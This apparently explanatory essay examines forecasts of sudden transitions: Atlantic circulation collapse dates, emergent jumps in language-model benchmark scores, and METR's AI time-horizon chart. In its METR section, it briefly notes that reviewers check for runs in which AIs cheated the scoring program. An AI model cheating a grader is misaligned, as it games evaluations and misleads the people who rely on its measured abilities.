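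| Simulated system | Result |
|---|---|
| Fold with independent shocks and a linear ramp | Worked, and beat two simpler methods |
| Fold with increasingly correlated shocks | Dates too early |
| Fold with a ramp that slows down | Dates too early |
| Fold with measurement errors that shrink over time | Dates too late |
| Two-variable ocean model with a linear ramp | Dates too early |
| Linear system that cannot tip, with increasingly correlated shocks | A finite date every time |

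The first row counts in the method's favour, since it shows that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. The last row is the most damaging. The fold equation contains a threshold whatever the values of its parameters, so fitting it to data can only estimate when a threshold would be reached, not show that one exists.

A good fit does not solve this problem. The Ditlevsens found that their residuals, the gaps between their fitted model and the data, were close to what that model predicted. But records from the two-variable ocean model passed the same check about equally well, and the method still predicted the collapse too early.

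Shocks in the real Atlantic probably aren't independent from month to month either. In the fitted equation, disturbances fade within months, but in large climate models the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. In a 150-year record, a natural swing lasting decades can easily look like the start of a collapse.

Forecasting methods can also be tested on simulated collapses in large climate models, where the date is known. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra produced the first AMOC collapse in such a model in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), and found that statistical warning signals depended on which stretch of the simulation they analysed. According to Ben-Yami and colleagues, the Ditlevsens' method could not date the collapse accurately from most 150-year stretches.

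Another difficulty is that the straight-line ramp extends into the future, while the logarithm of carbon dioxide keeps rising linearly only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy. The threshold may also move. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide very slowly in a climate model, and the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5°C of warming. When they raised it faster, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C. A forecaster would therefore need to know how quickly the world will warm, as well as by how much.

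### Other proxies and datasets

The second objection is that subpolar temperatures are an imperfect measure of the AMOC. Winds, clouds and air pollution also affect them, and their correlation with the flow changes over time. The subpolar gyre might also have its own tipping point, in which case the warning signals could be for a smaller, regional event.

The Ditlevsens' own robustness check shows how much the forecast depends on the proxy. Subtracting global warming once instead of twice moves the corrected date from 2065 to 2123, with a 95% interval of 2075 to 2288. Each central date lies outside the other's interval, although the proxies differ only in that multiplier. The Ditlevsens wrote that this did not change their overall conclusions. That is reasonable for their claim that the AMOC is losing stability, but much less so for their mid-century collapse date.

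The multiplier is open to doubt. In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (2026), Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues found that the same latitudes of the Pacific had warmed only 1.02 times as much as the global average. They also repeated the match to direct flow estimates and got a best factor of 0.29 or 0.92, depending on how they aligned the two series. They conclude that nothing in the data supports a factor of two, though they do not claim to have found the right one.

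The third objection concerns the temperature data. Ships' crews took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, fills the gaps with estimates that stay close to the average, which suppresses early fluctuations. As coverage improves, the recorded variance rises even if the ocean's behaviour has not changed, and the method uses rising variance as a sign of approaching collapse. Ben-Yami and colleagues compared several datasets and found variance rising over the whole period only in HadISST.

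They then applied the method to other combinations of proxy and dataset. With the Ditlevsens' proxy, the predicted dates ranged from this century for HadISST to the 3000s for another dataset, ERSSTv5. A different proxy, the temperature of the North Atlantic minus that of the South Atlantic, extended the range beyond 4700. A third dataset, HadCRUT5, comes in 200 versions that reflect possible measurement errors, and in some cases almost a quarter of the versions gave no collapse. In slides presenting the work, Ben-Yami and colleagues give a range of 2050 to 4780 for the main datasets and a latest date of 8065 among the 200 versions. Even a range of 2050 to 8065 is too narrow, because it omits the versions with no collapse.

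These calculations came before the correction to the Ditlevsens' code. Morr and colleagues repeated them with the corrected method and still got dates spread over thousands of years.

### A rival equation

Morr and colleagues also showed that the Ditlevsens' preferred proxy does not establish that a threshold exists. They replaced the squared term in the fold equation with a cubic one:

dX = −(A(X − m)³ + C(X − m) + λ)·dt + σ·dB

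When A is positive and C is negative, the equation can have two stable states with a fold between them. When both are positive, it has a single stable state for every value of λ, and X declines smoothly as the pressure grows. The fit can therefore produce either a collapse or a steady decline, depending on the data.

The best fit had C = 1.68, which means a steady decline. It matched the record at least as well as the fold did, and it did better on two standard scores that penalize extra parameters, by margins of 10 and 5. This doesn't prove that the AMOC is safe, because a one-variable cubic is no more realistic a model of the ocean than a one-variable fold. But both models fit the same 150 years of data, and only the fold predicts a collapse.

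The researchers then simulated 1,000 records from the fitted cubic, none of which had a tipping point ahead, and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The estimated tipping dates clustered around the middle of this century. About 75% of the records also passed the Ditlevsens' test for early-warning signals, the same share as for records from the fold equation, so neither the test nor the estimated date could be used to determine whether a tipping point was ahead.

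### How wide the interval should have been

There is reason to doubt the 95% interval even if one accepts the fold equation, the proxy and the dataset. Morr and colleagues traced much of its narrowness to a penalty that the Ditlevsens placed on small values of A. In the fold equation, the proxy temperature falls before the collapse by the starting value of α divided by 2A, which is about 1.8°C at the fitted A of 0.86. A smaller A means a larger fall and usually a later collapse, so penalizing small values makes the estimated date earlier.

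In one simulation with A = 0.05 and a true collapse date of 3924, the intervals from the Ditlevsens' original code almost never contained that date. Those from a repaired version contained it 45% of the time. This example is less worrying than it sounds, because at A = 0.05 the proxy would have to fall by about 31°C, which is physically absurd. Some penalty on small values of A is therefore sensible, although the Ditlevsens justified theirs on numerical grounds.

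A second simulation, which is harder to dismiss, used A = 0.4, with the proxy falling by 3.8°C and the true collapse in 2174. In about 15% of the runs, the method returned an interval that began no later than 2037 and ended no later than 2109, the bounds of the published forecast. Those intervals ended at least 65 years before the collapse. The problem was smaller when the simulations used the Ditlevsens' own fitted values, but nobody knows whether those values are right.

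Without the penalty, the interval becomes 2042 to 2834 with the original code and 2042 to 5108 with the repaired version. Morr and colleagues also tried a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with explicit prior beliefs about the parameters. With a milder penalty on small A, the calculation gave a median of 2122 and a 95% range of 2055 to 2512. This is probably the fairest estimate from this record, assuming the fold equation holds.

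For this reanalysis, the Ditlevsens explained how they had set the penalty and confirmed what they meant by their interval. Their 2025 correction fixes the code but keeps the same equation, proxy and dataset, so the main objections remain. Research on numerical methods continues, for example in *Choosing optimal Strang splitting estimators of nonlinear stochastic differential equation models* (2026). Other researchers still forecast when the transition will happen. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies machine learning to sea temperature and salinity and again puts it before mid-century. Better estimators can reduce the error in fitting a chosen model, but they can't replace measurements that nobody took in 1880 or predict future emissions.

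### A warning without a date

Niklas Boers, who co-wrote both critiques, told Science Media Centre Spain in 2023 that the data did support a loss of stability over the past century, but could not support a prediction of the year or even the decade of the collapse. It is consistent to accept the first claim and reject the second, because they need very different evidence.

Suppose the Ditlevsens' straight line starts in 1924 and reaches zero after 133 years, in 2057, but its slope could be up to 90% smaller or larger than estimated. The line would still be heading toward zero, so stability would have fallen. But the collapse date is calculated by dividing the starting distance from the threshold by the slope, so it could be anywhere from 1994 to 3254. If the uncertainty were slightly larger, so that the line could be flat, the range would have no upper end. Estimating the date also requires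 a formula for the threshold and a guess about future pressure on the system, neither of which is needed to show that stability has fallen.

Ben-Yami and colleagues found this contrast in real data. The decline in the recovery rate was still statistically significant after they accounted for uncertainties in the temperature datasets, but the same uncertainties gave collapse dates from 2050 to infinity. Ben-Yami, Bathiany and Boers have since co-written *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025), so their objection to predicting dates does not reflect general scepticism about the danger.

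The warning also has weaknesses. Morr and colleagues found that the Ditlevsens' proxy incorrectly averaged areas of different size and treated sea ice as if it were water at −1.8°C. Correcting these mistakes barely changes the estimated date, but the rises in variance and autocorrelation are then no longer significant by the Ditlevsens' own test. The evidence for lost stability now comes more from other proxies and from measures, such as the recovery rate, that account for correlated shocks. Even a real loss of stability may not lead to collapse, as the simulated records from the cubic equation show.

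Such signals may also appear too late to help. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warning signals up to 250 years before collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) used a simpler model and found that the usual indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Until shortly before tipping, records that tipped looked statistically the same as records that did not.

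Morr and colleagues still call for immediate action on climate change, and their results help explain why. Removing the penalty moved the late end of the interval back by centuries or millennia, but moved the early end only from 2037 to 2042. Governments could wait and learn more if they had a reliable date of 2500, but with an interval that runs from the 2040s to the distant future, they would have to cut emissions long before they knew which part of it was right. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf told Science Media Centre Spain that an AMOC collapse is a risk people should want to rule out with 99.9% certainty. By that standard, being unable to exclude a collapse in the next few decades is already a reason to act.

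## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores as models grow

AI developers can train small and large language models by the same recipe, so they can backtest a forecast of a sudden jump by fitting it to the small models and checking it against the larger ones. Climate scientists can't test a forecast of Atlantic tipping this way, because they can't rerun the ocean's circulation with a little more meltwater to see where it tips.

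Curves fitted to pretraining loss do well on this kind of test, but those fitted to benchmark scores often do badly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the models or the scoring methods cause this.

### The 2022 plots

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected published results and plotted test scores against training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a simple arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while some trained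 with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their best example is Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model without that redesign, and it beat chance, so GPT-3's flat scores had not shown a limit of the original design.

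The amount of compute at which scores jumped also varied between model families. A mid-sized PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, even though it was trained with less compute. Better training data may explain this.

### Twenty tokens in a row

Many of these jumps vanish under a different score, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the tokens are independent. If the answer has n tokens and the test gives no partial credit, the score is:

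exact match = pⁿ

When per-token accuracy on a 20-token answer rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match rate rises from 1% to 36%, while the average number of wrong tokens only falls from four to one.

Since the loss per token is −ln p, the formula equals e^(−n × loss), which connects it to compute. In the invented example below, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Tokens right | 20-token answers right |
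|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 41.0% | about 0% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 64.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 80.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 89.4% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.056 | 94.6% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 97.3% | 57% |

A forecaster who gave the first three models a 100-question test would probably record zero, zero and about one right answer, which shows no trend. If the forecaster had recorded the losses, the halving would be obvious, and the formula would give 33% for the fifth model.

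Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how many tokens needed correcting, instead of whether it was perfect, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but wrote many more questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They did not claim that every jump is an artefact.

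Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that an all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. Wei is right, so a jump created by the scoring method can still matter a great deal. A program that writes flawless 20-line scripts a third of the time is much more useful than one that makes an error in almost every script. This doesn't conflict with Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument, which is about whether the jump could have been predicted. Wei agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it predicted the all-or-nothing one, but had seen no substantial evidence that any could.

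The pⁿ formula can be far off when errors cluster in some answers. Suppose a model gets every token right on 60% of questions and half the tokens right on the rest. Its per-token accuracy is 80%, as in the table's third row, but its exact-match score is 60% rather than the 1% given by the formula. Errors in real answers cluster like this to some degree, so a forecaster has to check how the two scores are related in real models.

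### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain even when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text and plotted their scores against pretraining loss. Models with equal loss performed about equally, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the maths word problems of GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the researchers also tried two continuous scores, which still began to improve only after loss fell past a threshold.

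Plotting scores against loss works better here than plotting them against compute, but it doesn't solve the forecasting problem. Du and colleagues found the loss threshold of 2.2 by training models past it, and the number applies only to their mix of text and their tokenizer.

On multiple-choice tests, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a further obstacle to forecasting. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the remainder on text that is not among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, the probability of the right answer has doubled, but the model now gets the question wrong. On one set of science questions, the log-probability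 of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers measured the right answer's probability relative to the listed wrong options. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in the probabilities, did not restore the lost predictability. Some of the same researchers had recommended continuous scores like this one for forecasting in the 2023 paper, and the later result is an important qualification to that advice.

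Random variation between training runs can also produce sudden jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which small models were trained to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points at each size. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums than those in training and one that had not. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact matches. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to succeed. For such skills, a sensible forecast gives the probability of success at each size. Most published scaling plots show a single run per size, which isn't enough to estimate that probability.

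Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps within single training runs. They studied small language models of five sizes, with ten random starts at each size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right token stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing varied from run to run, though larger models learned earlier on average. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the change was real rather than a product of scoring, at least for simple skills in models far smaller than today's.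 Such jumps are also compatible with a smooth overall loss, which averages over a huge number of skills learned at different times.

### How often the fits hold

Trends fitted to the smoother tasks must still hold in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how benchmark scores relate to pretraining loss. Scores on 18 of them (39%) closely followed the expected straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

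Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves and did not score predictions of unseen models, so the 61% figure is not a failure rate for forecasts. A curve that is flat and then rises may be predictable with a different formula. Their result does show that a straight line can't be assumed without checking the data. They also found that the shape depended on the experiment. One commonsense test gave a clean trend in one group's models and an irregular one in another's, and changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

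A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and related accuracy Q directly to compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

This is the 20-token formula in another form. If an answer is right with probability e^(−n × loss) and loss falls as a power of compute, then −ln Q must also fall as a power of compute. The team fitted the two constants, A and α, separately for each of twelve benchmarks and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

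These forecasts are good, but they hardly conflict with what Wei and colleagues found. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how scores will continue to rise after the rise has begun, whereas Wei and colleagues were asking about its start.

### Forecasting from models that score near zero

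To predict when a flat benchmark score will start to rise, a forecaster needs another measurement that is already improving. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got one by giving small models extra training on the task, which makes the jump appear at a smaller model size. They varied the amount of extra training and fitted a trend to the change in the size at which the jump appeared. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability without the extra training.

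Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead fed models the text of expert solutions and recorded how well they predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of a solution. Forecasts across an 18-fold range of compute had about half the error of existing methods. In a separate test, a combination of these measures ranked 18 models much as hard reasoning benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with only 0.36 for loss on general web text. The low correlation for web text is a reason to be cautious about inferring abilities from any general loss record, including OpenAI's.

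The longest reach so far comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made the benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden, or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Small models that score near zero unaided do better with hints, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results:

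accuracy = the larger of F and B + (A − B)/(1 + e^(−(aC + bH + d)))

C is the logarithm of compute and H is the strength of the hint. F is a floor, A and B are the upper and lower ends of a sigmoid, and a, b and d set its position and steepness. In the formula, raising H by one has the same effect as raising C by b/a. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without a hint.

In the main test, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of one trained with a thousand times more. Their forecast, which used hints, was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Near-zero scores barely constrain the ordinary fit, so it could be far off. In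 one case it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%.

This is strong evidence that models scoring near zero contain usable information about how larger ones will perform. It is weaker evidence that the method can tell whether a jump is coming. If accuracy with hints improves with compute (a is positive), the formula predicts that unaided accuracy will eventually rise to A. The fold equation for the Atlantic had the same weakness. Model families whose scores never rose above zero would be a good check for false alarms, but the main results exclude them as trivial and an appendix covers them. The method also needs several training runs at each model size. When most sizes had only one run, the average error of the GSM8K forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

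*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is one of the few studies to test both prediction intervals and false alarms. It covers sudden jumps in ability during the training of small models. Its method uses an internal change known to precede a particular ability, and predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the training step at which that change occurs. Across four evaluations, 39 of 40 outcomes fell within the predicted intervals, and there were no false alarms in 33 runs designed to cause them. The choice of precursor matters a great deal, since a cruder version of the signal failed all ten times in one setting. Whether the method works on frontier models is unknown.

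### From a smooth measure to a date

A forecaster can use a smooth measure to predict when a jump will happen, however steep it is, if the measure tracks the task in question and the forecaster knows what value of it corresponds to success. Suppose someone predicts that a future model will get 95% of tokens right, and it gets 93%. The score on 20-token answers is then 23% instead of 36%, a large miss. But in the invented example, where loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute, about three times more compute would close the gap. If developers increased compute fourfold a year, the model would reach the predicted score about ten months late. With longer answers the climb would be steeper, but the same proportional error in the loss would still delay the predicted score by about ten months.

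The value that corresponds to success is harder to find. For exact matches, arithmetic gives a first guess. For MMLU, Du and colleagues had to train models past the threshold to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, still lists forecasting such thresholds from small models as an open problem. Hints and expert solutions are promising substitutes, but they require a benchmark with worked solutions, so forecasters can't use them to anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to test.

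All these forecasts also give an amount of compute. To turn that into a calendar date, a forecaster must also predict how fast compute will grow and how training methods will change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can shift benchmark scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. A threshold measured under one training method may therefore be reached earlier under the next, as happened when the mid-sized PaLM model beat larger rivals.

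## What METR's time-horizon chart measures

METR's time-horizon chart plots each model's horizon directly against its release date, so forecasters don't have to convert compute into dates. Anyone can extend the line to estimate when AI should manage a month-long project, and most AI forecasts that give dates now start from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, has called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

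The hours on the vertical axis are estimated with a statistical model rather than measured directly. How much to trust the line depends on that model and on how closely METR's tasks resemble the work forecasters care about.

### From test results to hours

Until late 2026, the chart used 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe them as self-contained jobs, such as writing a function or training a classifier, that a program marks pass or fail. Engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead. According to METR, each AI gets six runs at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

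METR's original method fits a logistic curve for each AI:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side, the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for t gives the two horizons that METR reports:

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

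80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

An AI with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

Both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% one. Thomas Kwa, who helped create the chart, points out in a list of its limits for METR that an AI's 80% horizon can fall when the AI improves on long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

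The logistic shape is also a convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles, tries a curve in which the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves rank the AIs in much the same order and give similar horizons, but they can differ noticeably at 80%. Under pure exponential decay, an AI with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes always has an 80% horizon of 41 minutes, compared with 26 in the logistic example.

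A 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 AIs in their data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have been. Running an AI again on the same task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks are near that length. METR had few long tasks, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

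### The doubling time

METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line through the leading models. It estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the steady growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize other parts of the analysis, do not dispute this finding.

METR's original paper of March 2025 put the doubling time of its time horizon at about seven months. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of 210 days for the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* summarizes the new trends as doubling every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for models from 2025 alone. Its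 author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Growth in the time horizon has not slowed much so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on enlarged task sets. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by 10. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about two years at the older, seven-month pace and about one year at the newer one.

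### Errors in the human times

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take humans, so errors in those times affect every point on the chart. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain.

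METR drops failed human attempts when estimating how long a task takes, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if an engineer gives up after five hours, the task probably takes more than five hours, and counting such attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger error is possible if METR's engineers, as a group, were unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between individuals would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

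The reason the doubling time survives is simple algebra. Suppose every task really takes c times as long as METR recorded. Then every horizon is also c times as long:

log₂(true horizon) = log₂(measured horizon) + log₂ c

The last term is the same for every model, so it shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. With c = 2.3 the line shifts by 1.2 doublings, which moves each milestone earlier or later by a little over four months at the current pace. That is a large error in a statement about what AI can do today but a small one in a forecast of the 2030s.

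An error that grows with task length does change the slope. If the true time is proportional to t^γ instead of t, then:

log₂(true horizon) = γ·log₂(measured horizon) + constant

The slope is now γ times as steep, so the true doubling time is the measured one divided by γ. Kwa argues that this matters little over the whole chart, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If a 2.3-fold error builds up gradually over that range, it adds or removes 1.2 doublings and changes the slope by 9%.

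The same error would affect the recent trend more. Suppose it builds up only between 2-hour and 16-hour tasks, which are three doublings apart. If METR has underestimated the length of the long tasks, the true gap is 4.2 doublings, and the true doubling time is 2.6 months rather than the measured 3.6. If METR has overestimated it, the gap is only 1.8 doublings and the true doubling time is six months, about the pace that ryan_greenblatt gave for 2024.

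There are reasons to worry about an error like this. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Most of the long tasks also have no timed human attempts, so their lengths are guesses. Kwa passes on a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that a consistent error in these guesses could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The robustness result is therefore good evidence about the slope since 2019 but much weaker evidence about the slope over the past year, which short-range forecasts use.

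### A scale with a flat stretch

The hours would not be a uniform scale of difficulty even if the human times were perfectly accurate. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing METR's straight line between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve, the same for every AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the AIs that tried it, its human time, and its similarity to other tasks.

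The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take a person 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 3 minutes. An AI whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by splitting the tasks into five groups, fitting their models to four and predicting the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, and their models beat the straight-line version on all twelve scoring measures. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The correction makes almost no difference for the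 strongest AIs.

Another analysis of METR's tasks, *BRIDGE* (2026), found that a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a line can fit well over that whole range but still be wrong for one stretch in the middle.

The flat stretch matters because it can make steady progress look like a change of pace. An AI that improves steadily might normally double its horizon every four months. If each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes takes only a quarter as much improvement, the AI would go from 2 to 30 minutes, nearly four doublings, in about four months instead of sixteen. The chart would show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though the AI had improved at the same rate throughout.

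METR's chart does not show that burst because METR's straight-line assumption in effect smoothed over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that does not use hours. When rescaled to fit the chart, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. That is reassuring for anyone using the chart to judge whether AI is improving steadily, but some of the published figures are better read as ability scores than as hours.

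The longest tasks in the 228-task set take about 30 hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line after that, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. Horizons could rise sharply without any unusual progress if week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, or their growth could level off if long projects need an ability that short ones do not. Forecasts of month-long and year-long horizons depend on this unmeasured part of the scale.

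It is also unclear what such a horizon means. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who works completely alone. METR's tasks did not involve working with other people, so they could not settle the question. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could also give very different trends.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

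METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to work in general. Kwa reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and don't require knowing a company's history.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, his estimate of the time horizon on METR's tasks is 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. Naam concludes that extrapolations of the chart badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

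Naam estimates the benchmark side of the comparison from each model's ECI score. As a rough check, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An error that large is hard to believe, but a smaller one is quite possible because the rule dates from the launch of the index and Naam has to extend it to newer models. If a doubling now takes 6 points instead of 5, a model 30 points above those used to set the rule has gained five doublings instead of six, and the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 17-fold.

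Naam also gives a more dramatic comparison, in which the benchmark horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This comparison deserves less weight because it uses the best model available at the time instead of each company's own model, so it partly measures the lead of one model over another. METR also considered its measurements unreliable beyond a threshold well below 26.7 hours.

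Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Numbers in OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), provide a check on the 12-minute figure. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

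| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With each band placed at its geometric midpoint, METR's logistic curve through the two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier, was about 12 hours, so there is a gap at 50% too, though it is much smaller than the gap at 80%.

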